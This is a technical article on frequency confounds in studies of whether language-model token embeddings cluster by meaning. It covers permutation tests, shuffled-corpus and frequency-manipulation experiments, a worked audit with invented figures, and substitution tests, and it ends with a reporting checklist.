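Cui and colleagues considered this problem and concluded that they could treat the errors as independent, based on Durbin–Watson tests, which check whether successive errors are correlated. The test statistic is near 2 if they aren't and about 1.9 if the correlation is 0.05, so an analyst could easily overlook a correlation large enough to matter.

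A permutation test on a similarity matrix should shuffle whole tokens. If "court" takes the place of "river", its whole row and column move with it, so the high similarities of a hub (a token similar to many others) stay together in every shuffle. Ecologists and social scientists call this a Mantel test when it compares two matrices. Shuffling the 4,950 pairwise similarities among 100 tokens separately would scatter the hub's high similarities over unrelated pairs and make chance results look less variable than they are.

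With control variables, there is another complication. Shuffling the tokens freely breaks the link between similarity and meaning, but also the link between similarity and frequency, which should stay. One answer is to swap tokens only within frequency bands. Another is the Freedman–Lane procedure, described in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*. Adapted to pairs of tokens, it works like this:

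1. Fit the full regression and record the t-statistic for semantic relation, meaning its coefficient divided by its standard error.
2. Fit the regression without semantic relation, and save each pair's predicted similarity and residual (the part the regression didn't predict).
3. Arrange the residuals in a matrix with one row and one column per token. Shuffle the rows and columns in the same order, then add the predicted similarities back.
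4. Fit the full regression to these new similarities and record the t-statistic again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, then compute p = (b + 1)/(m + 1).

For network data, *Constructing, conducting and interpreting animal social network analysis* recommends double semi-partialling, which also shuffles residuals. Both methods are approximate because the effects of the control variables are estimated. They also assume residuals are interchangeable between tokens. If rare tokens have noisier similarities, shuffling residuals within frequency bands is safer.

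### When a linear term misses the effect

Including frequency in a regression doesn't guarantee that its effect has been controlled for. Zhou and colleagues found that, for BERT, adding log frequency to a model of human similarity ratings raised the explained variance only from 44.3% to 44.6%, even though frequency clearly affected the cosines. Part of the reason may be that frequency doesn't shift the cosines by a fixed amount.

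The earlier account of spread in contextual vectors suggests that frequency multiplies similarity instead. In the example where two words' mean vectors had a cosine of 0.8, greater spread cut the average cosine between their occurrences from 0.56 to 0.40. If the means had a cosine of 0.2, the same spread would cut the average only from 0.14 to 0.10. Adding a single number to the cosines of frequent words therefore can't correct both.

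An interaction term, which multiplies semantic relation by mean log frequency, lets the effect of semantic relation vary with frequency in the regression. Estimating a separate average cosine for every combination of two frequency bands is more flexible. Ten bands give 55 combinations, including each band with itself. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues used such averages, each from 500 random pairs, to describe their word vectors. A researcher can subtract the relevant average from each cosine, or express the cosine as a percentile among random pairs from the same two bands.

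Plotting the residuals against frequency is a good check. When Zhou and colleagues predicted cosines from human ratings alone, the errors on held-out pairs had a correlation of −0.18 with frequency. Adding a linear frequency term to the regression removes any linear trend from the data used for fitting, but a curved one can remain.

### Training on shuffled text

The strongest evidence that a pattern isn't semantic comes from training new vectors on a shuffled corpus. Putting all the words in random order keeps every word's count but leaves only chance co-occurrences, so any structure in these vectors must come from the counts, the training method or the random starting values.

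Valentini and colleagues did this in their study of similarity, using a Wikipedia corpus of 1.2 billion words. Words with more than about 10,000 occurrences had high cosines with one another in word2vec, GloVe and FastText, whereas without a frequency effect the average cosine would have been the same for every combination of bands. The dependence on frequency also appeared with Euclidean distance and in all 78 combinations of training settings they tried.

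After one pass through the shuffled text, word2vec's rare words still had fairly high cosines with each other, probably because they had hardly moved from their starting positions. By the end of training, frequent words were the most similar. In the output matrices of language models, by contrast, rare words cluster together. The shuffled result therefore supports the general claim that frequency affects similarity, but not a claim about the direction of the effect in a transformer.

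The effect can distort conclusions about society. Researchers measure gender bias in text by taking a word's average cosine with female words such as "she" and subtracting its average cosine with male words such as "he". Valentini and colleagues applied this measure to vectors trained on five shuffled copies of Wikipedia. Shuffling removes any real association between a word and either gender, but frequent words still came out as male. For both word2vec and GloVe, the bias grew with frequency and was large for words that occurred about 10,000 times or more.

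Frequent words probably end up closer to "he" because it is the more frequent pronoun, occurring 11.8 million times in that corpus compared with 3.5 million for "she". An alternative measure, based directly on how often a word occurs near male and female words, showed no clear trend with frequency, though its scores were skewed slightly male throughout. However, it counts only direct co-occurrence, so it can't detect synonyms.

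Oyama and colleagues used shuffling to correct the inflated information gain of rare words. They computed information gain in ten shuffled corpora and subtracted the average from the value in the original corpus. This needs only new counts, but correcting vector norms the same way would have meant retraining the vectors on each shuffled corpus, which they considered too much computation.

For norms, they estimated the baseline from the real text. They sorted words into narrow frequency bands of at least 50 words and took the third percentile of squared norm in each, assuming that the norms of the least informative words reflect frequency alone. Subtracting this baseline raised the probability that a random proper noun scored above a random verb from 0.66 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance. The method would overcorrect in a band where even the least informative words are quite informative. It also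 corrects a property of single words, so it can't be applied directly to the similarity of pairs.

There are at least three ways to shuffle a transformer's training data. Reordering words within each document would keep legal terms together, and a model with a long context could learn from that. Shuffling whole words across the corpus removes topics but keeps each word's fragments together, so it would show what subword splitting does in the absence of meaning. Shuffling tokens across the corpus also separates the fragments, so the best possible prediction at every position is each token's overall frequency.

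Subtracting the shuffled model's cosines from the real model's would be a mistake, because the shuffled model shows which patterns can arise without meaning, but not how much of each is present in the real model. Valentini and colleagues found that frequency was more prominent in the vectors trained on shuffled text, where there was little else to learn.

### Changing frequencies on purpose

A more precise experiment keeps the text meaningful and changes how often chosen words occur. In their study of similarity, Valentini and colleagues randomly removed Wikipedia sentences containing "he" until the word's count fell from 11.7 million to 1 million, 100,000 or 10,000. The count of "she" hardly changed. Because the removal was random, "he" kept roughly the same mix of contexts.

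The gender bias of other words changed substantially anyway. In GloVe, as "he" became rarer, frequent words moved towards "she" and rare words towards "he". When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" appeared more female than "hostess", and "lioness" could appear more male than "wrestler". Similar shifts occurred with "african" and "european" and with "rich" and "poor".

Two suggested controls are choosing comparison words with similar frequencies and copying documents at random until the frequencies match. But copying raises a word's count without giving it new contexts, so it removes only part of the difference between rare and common words.

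A similar experiment could settle several open questions about transformers. A researcher could choose a thousand single-token words, remove 90% of the occurrences of a randomly selected half, and train one small model on the edited text and another on the original. Random assignment would make the two halves similar in meaning, form and original frequency. If the reduced words moved closer to unrelated rare tokens, the cause would be their lower frequency or the smaller number of contexts that results. Training the original model twice with different random starting values would show how much neighbour lists change by chance.

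Deleting whole passages would also reduce the counts of related words. Replacing the word with a new token would avoid this, but the new token would be a near-perfect synonym, so it would have to be left out of the neighbour lists. The results might also depend on model size, so it would be worth repeating the experiment at two or three sizes.

### When adjusting removes real meaning

A common objection to controlling for frequency is that frequency is partly a result of meaning. People write about water more often than about isotopes because water matters more in everyday life, and drug names are rare because they are specialized. If a token's meaning affects its vector partly through its frequency, holding frequency constant removes part of the effect of meaning, which statisticians call over-control.

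The objection is sound, but its force depends on the question. Frequency also varies for reasons unrelated to meaning, such as which websites a developer collected, and two spellings of the same word can differ greatly in count. The right comparison follows from the causal question, which the researcher should state first:

| Question | Analysis |
|---|---|
| Are these tokens close together in this model, for whatever reason? | Unadjusted similarity |
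| Are they closer than unrelated tokens that are equally common and have the same form? | Matched sets, or regression with controls |
| Would they still be close if the training text mentioned them more or less often? | Retraining with altered frequencies |

A claim that a model groups legal terms by meaning normally needs support from the second analysis, but the first is the one needed by someone who only wants to know which tokens a search tool will return together.

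Reporting both the adjusted and unadjusted results shows readers how much the adjustment matters. If the average similarity among drug names is 0.18 higher than among random tokens and 0.09 higher than among matched ones, the remaining 0.09 is evidence for something beyond frequency and form. The 0.09 removed by matching could be an artefact or an effect of meaning that operates through frequency, and the comparison doesn't show which. Adjustment can also increase an effect. The members of a group that includes both very common and very rare tokens may seem dissimilar until the researcher allows for their differences in frequency.

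Some controls are more likely than others to remove the semantic signal being measured. Ciapparelli and colleagues did not control for several experimental conditions, such as whether a phrase was meaningful, because doing so might have removed that signal. Yet they did control for concreteness, which is arguably part of a word's meaning. Controlling for string overlap carries the same risk, since words like "shame" and "ashamed" look alike because they are related. Norm needs the most caution, because it is a property of the vector under test and can encode how informative a word is. It is therefore sensible to add the controls one at a time, starting with frequency and ending with norm, and to report the semantic effect at each step.

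## Auditing a claim of semantic grouping

Matching, hub removal, a second similarity measure and a spelling baseline each rule out a different explanation for a group, so a full audit uses all four. The example below applies them to invented figures.

### A complete test with invented figures

Suppose someone claims that a model groups legal terms by meaning. The researcher takes 40 single-token terms from a law dictionary and finds each term's ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity among the 20,000 whole-word tokens in the vocabulary. This gives 400 neighbour slots, and the score is the number filled by other legal terms.

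If neighbours were drawn at random from the vocabulary, a legal term would fill a slot with probability 39/19,999, or about 0.2%, so we would expect legal terms to fill fewer than one of the 400 slots. Suppose they actually fill 32, or 8%. This is about 40 times the naive baseline, and a researcher who stopped here would report a strong semantic group.

The covariate table shows that all 40 legal terms are in one band of 500 rare tokens. If their neighbours were drawn at random from that band, each neighbour would have a 39/499 (7.8%) chance of being another legal term, and legal terms would fill about 31 neighbour slots. Any 40 tokens from the band would then score about as well as the legal terms.

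The researcher needs to check what share of the band tokens' neighbours are also in the band. For random sets of 40 tokens, the average score is 7.8% multiplied by that share. If the share were half, the baseline would be 3.9%, or 16 neighbour slots, and a score of 32 would be twice the score expected from frequency.

To see how much scores vary by chance, the researcher draws 999 random sets of 40 from the band and scores each one. Suppose 480 of them score at least 32 slots. The p-value is then 481/1,000, or 0.48, so this test gives no evidence that the legal terms cluster because of their meaning. The model may still represent legal meaning in its later layers, or in a way that checking ten neighbours doesn't detect.

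Now suppose the score was 120 slots, or 30%, and none of the 999 sets reached it. The p-value is 1/1,000, the lowest this test can give. The effect size is more informative because it shows that each term has three legal neighbours on average, compared with 0.8 in a matched set. A score of 48 slots might also have a low p-value, but it would mean only 1.2 legal neighbours per term.

The 120 slots then go through the remaining checks. In this example, all neighbours stay in the band, and none of 999 newly drawn sets reaches the observed score in any row.

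| Check | Legal terms | Slots filled by legal terms | Matched average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 40 | 120 of 400 (30%) | 31 (7.8%) |
| Euclidean distance | 40 | 104 of 400 (26%) | 31 (7.8%) |
| Cosine, without one hub | 39 | 88 of 390 (23%) | 30 (7.6%) |
| Cosine, without the hub, one form per word | 28 | 56 of 280 (20%) | 18 (6.4%) |

The Euclidean score is nearly as high as the cosine score, so the group doesn't depend on ignoring vector length. A fall to 31 slots would have been harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the legal terms' vectors differ a lot in length or that short, unrelated vectors had displaced them from the Euclidean lists. The norm column of the covariate table would help distinguish these two explanations.

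The hub is one of the 40 legal terms. It appears in 35 of the other 39 legal lists, but also in thousands of unrelated ones, and it fails the test for under-trained tokens. Excluding it removes those 35 appearances and the three legal neighbours in its own list. Other legal terms fill six of the vacated places, so the score falls to 88. A fall to about 30 would have meant that the apparent group was an artifact of one junk token. A rise would have meant that hubs outside the group had been taking up places in the legal lists.

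The last row controls for spelling by keeping only one form of each word. This removes eleven of the remaining terms, such as "plaintiffs" where "plaintiff" is already in the set, and leaves 28 legal terms in a band of 420 tokens. The score is still three times the matched average. If it had fallen to 18 slots, that would have meant the original effect came from legal words being close to their own plurals.

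Different words can also share an ending. Suppose ten of the 28 terms end in "-tion", like "arbitration", and the band has 30 non-legal words with the same ending. On average, the list for one of the ten contains 0.9 of the other legal "-tion" words and 0.9 of the non-legal ones. That is 10% of the nine available legal words but only 3% of the non-legal ones. The 3% is close to the 2.4% chance that any token in the band has of being in a list, so the ending by itself explains little here.

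The claim holds, but the effect shrinks from 30% to 20% of slots. These 28 words are closer to one another than equally rare words are, and the confounds tested do not explain the remaining effect. The words might be close because they all belong to formal writing, so equally rare words from formal but non-legal texts would be a useful comparison.

### The semantic experiments on Pythia and OLMo

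Papadimitriou and Prince tested several hypotheses about meaning and grammar at once, each defined from outside sources. For meaning, they used human ratings of the 353 word pairs in WordSim-353 and the 999 in SimLex-999. For grammar, they set the distance between two words to 0 if they shared a label and 1 otherwise. The labels were parts of speech, Wiktionary tags, and VerbNet classes, which group verbs by the kinds of arguments they take.

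They compared these distances with the distances between embeddings using Kendall's τ. This takes two word pairs at a time and checks whether both measures agree on which pair is closer. With C agreements, D disagreements and no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

The correlations given near the start for Pythia, 0.56 for similarity and 0.21 for relatedness, are values of τ. Without ties, they would mean that Pythia agrees with the ratings on 78% of similarity comparisons and about 60% of relatedness comparisons. GloVe vectors scored 0.59 for similarity and 0.50 for relatedness. Since word vectors can predict the relatedness ratings, noise in those ratings is unlikely to explain Pythia's low score.

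The study controls well for several of the problems in this audit. It uses only whole words and a rank-based distance, and other distances gave nearly the same semantic results. The main semantic finding also held in OLMo and in the output embeddings.

The whole-word restriction removed few SimLex pairs, since at least 983 of the 999 had both words in the vocabulary. The result therefore describes fairly common words.

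The experiments didn't control for frequency. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) warns that choosing benchmark words from several frequency bands doesn't stop frequency from distorting cosine similarity. If people also tended to give higher ratings to pairs of words with similar frequencies, some of the agreement between ratings and embeddings would come from frequency.

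By the formula for partial correlation, which also works for Kendall's τ, frequency accounts for all of the correlation between embedding distances and ratings if the product of frequency's correlations with each equals that correlation. For a correlation of 0.56, frequency would have to correlate at about 0.75 with both, which seems implausibly high for a benchmark of ordinary words. For 0.21, about 0.46 with each would be enough. Frequency may contribute to both results, but it is unlikely to explain most of the first.

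The match with SimLex was close to its final level within 10,000 training steps, while the grouping by frequency rank kept getting stronger. This difference in timing also suggests that frequency was not driving the match.

The grammatical results are weaker evidence because the correlations were lower. Frequency could produce a correlation of 0.04 by correlating at only 0.2 with each of the two measures being compared. Parts of speech also differ greatly in frequency, since determiners and prepositions are among the most common words. Wiktionary marks some words as rare or archaic, so if the hypothesis included those tags, it would partly measure frequency directly.

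Papadimitriou and Prince include a random baseline that controls for the number and size of groups by matching VerbNet's classes on both. But they don't describe matching the random words by frequency. If one verb class contains mostly common verbs and another mostly rare ones, the real classes will group words by frequency and the random ones won't. Shuffling verbs between classes within narrow frequency bands would be a stronger test. The checkpoints are public, so this wouldn't require training a new model.

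Papadimitriou and Prince acknowledge that their design can't separate frequency from some of the other factors they tested, and they suggest tracking how the representations of individual words change. The similarity result is still good evidence that the embeddings of common words reflect meaning, but the results for parts of speech and verb classes need a frequency-matched baseline before they can support a similar conclusion.

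### Swapping a token for its neighbour

A group can pass every test so far and still be weak evidence of how the model uses the tokens. A substitution test replaces a token in a sentence with one of its neighbours and measures how much the output changes. If the model gives nearly the same predictions after "claimant" as after "plaintiff", the two tokens are interchangeable in that sentence.

A common measure of the change is the KL divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities. Suppose three possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If a swap changes them to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.03. If it changes them to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the divergence is 0.70.

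Outputs can differ even when vectors look similar. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra compared the vectors of words such as "bank" in sentences that called for different meanings (*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, 2026). In Qwen2.5-32B, the median cosine distance between the two uses rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle ones, then fell to 0.42 in the late layers. But the next-token predictions computed from those vectors diverged most in the late layers. GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B showed the same pattern.

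Scott and colleagues also copied the vector from one sentence into the other. When they did this in the late layers, about 95% of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the source sentence. Some of this match is expected, because little computation remains between the last layers and the output. They also kept only word pairs whose predictions differed clearly, which made a large final divergence likely. Still, the fall in cosine distance shows that similar late-layer vectors don't guarantee similar predictions.

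Nearest neighbours are also often poor substitutes. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) examined methods that try to fool a model by replacing words with supposed synonyms, and classified many of the proposed replacements as wrong senses, other forms of the same word or antonyms. One embedding-based method offered "Circa", "Dates" and "Sur" as replacements for "On".

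This matters when a study treats replacing a token with a neighbour as a small change that preserves meaning. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) replaces a token with one of its nearest neighbours and tests whether the distribution of outputs changes. The method is meant to measure the token's importance, but a token could also seem important because the neighbour is a bad replacement.

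### How frequency affects substitution tests

The token-perturbation study by Conti and colleagues shows how frequency can affect such a test. In their film-review model, they replaced tokens with their nearest cosine neighbours and measured how far the sentence's embeddings moved. Rarer tokens produced larger shifts, and the smallest shifts came mainly from punctuation marks and numbers.

They suggest that common tokens are more likely to have neighbours with similar meanings, while rare tokens carry more of a sentence's meaning. Both explanations are plausible, but vector length could have a similar effect. Since only one token changes, the shift is essentially the Euclidean distance between the old token's vector and the new one's. At a cosine of 0.6, two vectors of norm 1 are 0.89 apart, while two of norm 1.5 are 1.34 apart. If rare tokens have longer vectors in this model, they will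 produce larger shifts even when their neighbours are equally good substitutes.

The study also measured changes in the embeddings and hidden states, not in the model's verdict on the review. A large shift might leave that verdict unchanged, so the results don't show that replacing a rare token affects behaviour more.

Measuring the model's output instead doesn't remove the problem. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) tested whether language models prefer a grammatical sentence, such as "Victoria finds this book", to an ungrammatical one, "Victoria finds these book". White and Arase generated 67,000 such pairs at each of three levels of word frequency. The typical noun, verb or adjective at the lowest level was about 160 times rarer than at the highest.

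In seven base models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, the average log probability per word was 2.6 lower for sentences with the rarest words than for those with the most common ones, a factor of about 13 per word if the logarithms are natural. But the models' accuracy at choosing the grammatical sentence was only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points lower for the rarest words than for the most common. Swapping in a rare token can therefore make a sentence much less probable without changing the model's grammatical preferences much.

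Rare words can also cause real failures. White and Arase found the largest declines where success depended on a property of a particular word, such as whether a noun refers to a living thing or whether a verb can take an object. *LongTail-Swap* (2025), which swaps words within pairs of sentences, reports that performance drops sharply from frequent to rare words. Two rare synonyms might therefore fail a substitution test because the model has learned little about either of them.

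*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) found large differences in training frequency between the words that adversarial attacks replaced and their substitutes. So if an attack changes a classifier's answer, we can't assume that the change in meaning was responsible.

In a fairer test, the researcher replaces "plaintiff" with "claimant", then with a non-legal noun of the same frequency and form, and compares how much each swap changes the output over many sentences. If "claimant" changes the output less, it is the better substitute for a reason other than frequency. If the two substitutes also have the same cosine with "plaintiff", the comparison tests whether the legal label predicts anything that cosine doesn't.

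Comparing two continuations of the same altered sentence, such as "lawsuit" and "recipe", also helps. Any general penalty for the rare word affects both, so much of it cancels when the researcher subtracts one log probability from the other. The matched noun is still necessary, because an unfamiliar word could make the model's predictions less certain for everything that follows.

The task also has to depend on meaning. In the copying task that Bayat Makou and colleagues used, a model receives a sequence such as "A B C D", then later "A B C" again, and has to predict "D". The same rule applies to any tokens, so success after a swap would show only that the model can copy the new token.

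Tokens that are equivalent by construction provide a positive control. Schäfer and colleagues fine-tuned their model, which had duplicated tokens, on a set of language-understanding tasks called GLUE, using only one copy of each token. Accuracy was 71% both with those copies and with the copies that the model hadn't seen in fine-tuning. The test can therefore detect interchangeable tokens, at least on average, but an average over ordinary text could easily hide failures on rare copies.

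Natural near-duplicates such as "now" and "Now" had an average cosine of about 0.4, half that of the copies. The models had only about 100 million parameters, so these values aren't cut-offs for larger models. Running the same substitution test on a few known near-duplicates in the model under study would give a better idea of what counts as a small change in output.

### What to report

To judge a claim that a model groups tokens by meaning, a reader needs to know:

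- the exact model and tokenizer, the matrix or layer, and whether the input and output embeddings are tied
- where the group came from, the full list of tokens, and whether the researcher chose them before seeing any neighbour lists
- the corpus used for token counts, and the frequency range of the group and its matched sets
- whether the tokens are whole words, which spellings and forms the study kept, and how it combined the pieces of split words
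- the similarity measure, the number of neighbours and any correction to the vectors
- which tokens the study excluded as under-trained or as hubs, and the result with and without them
- the observed score, the average and range over the matched sets, the number of sets and the p-value
- how many other groups, layers and measures the researcher tried
- for a substitution test, the sentences, the frequencies of the original and replacement tokens, and the change that matched replacements produced
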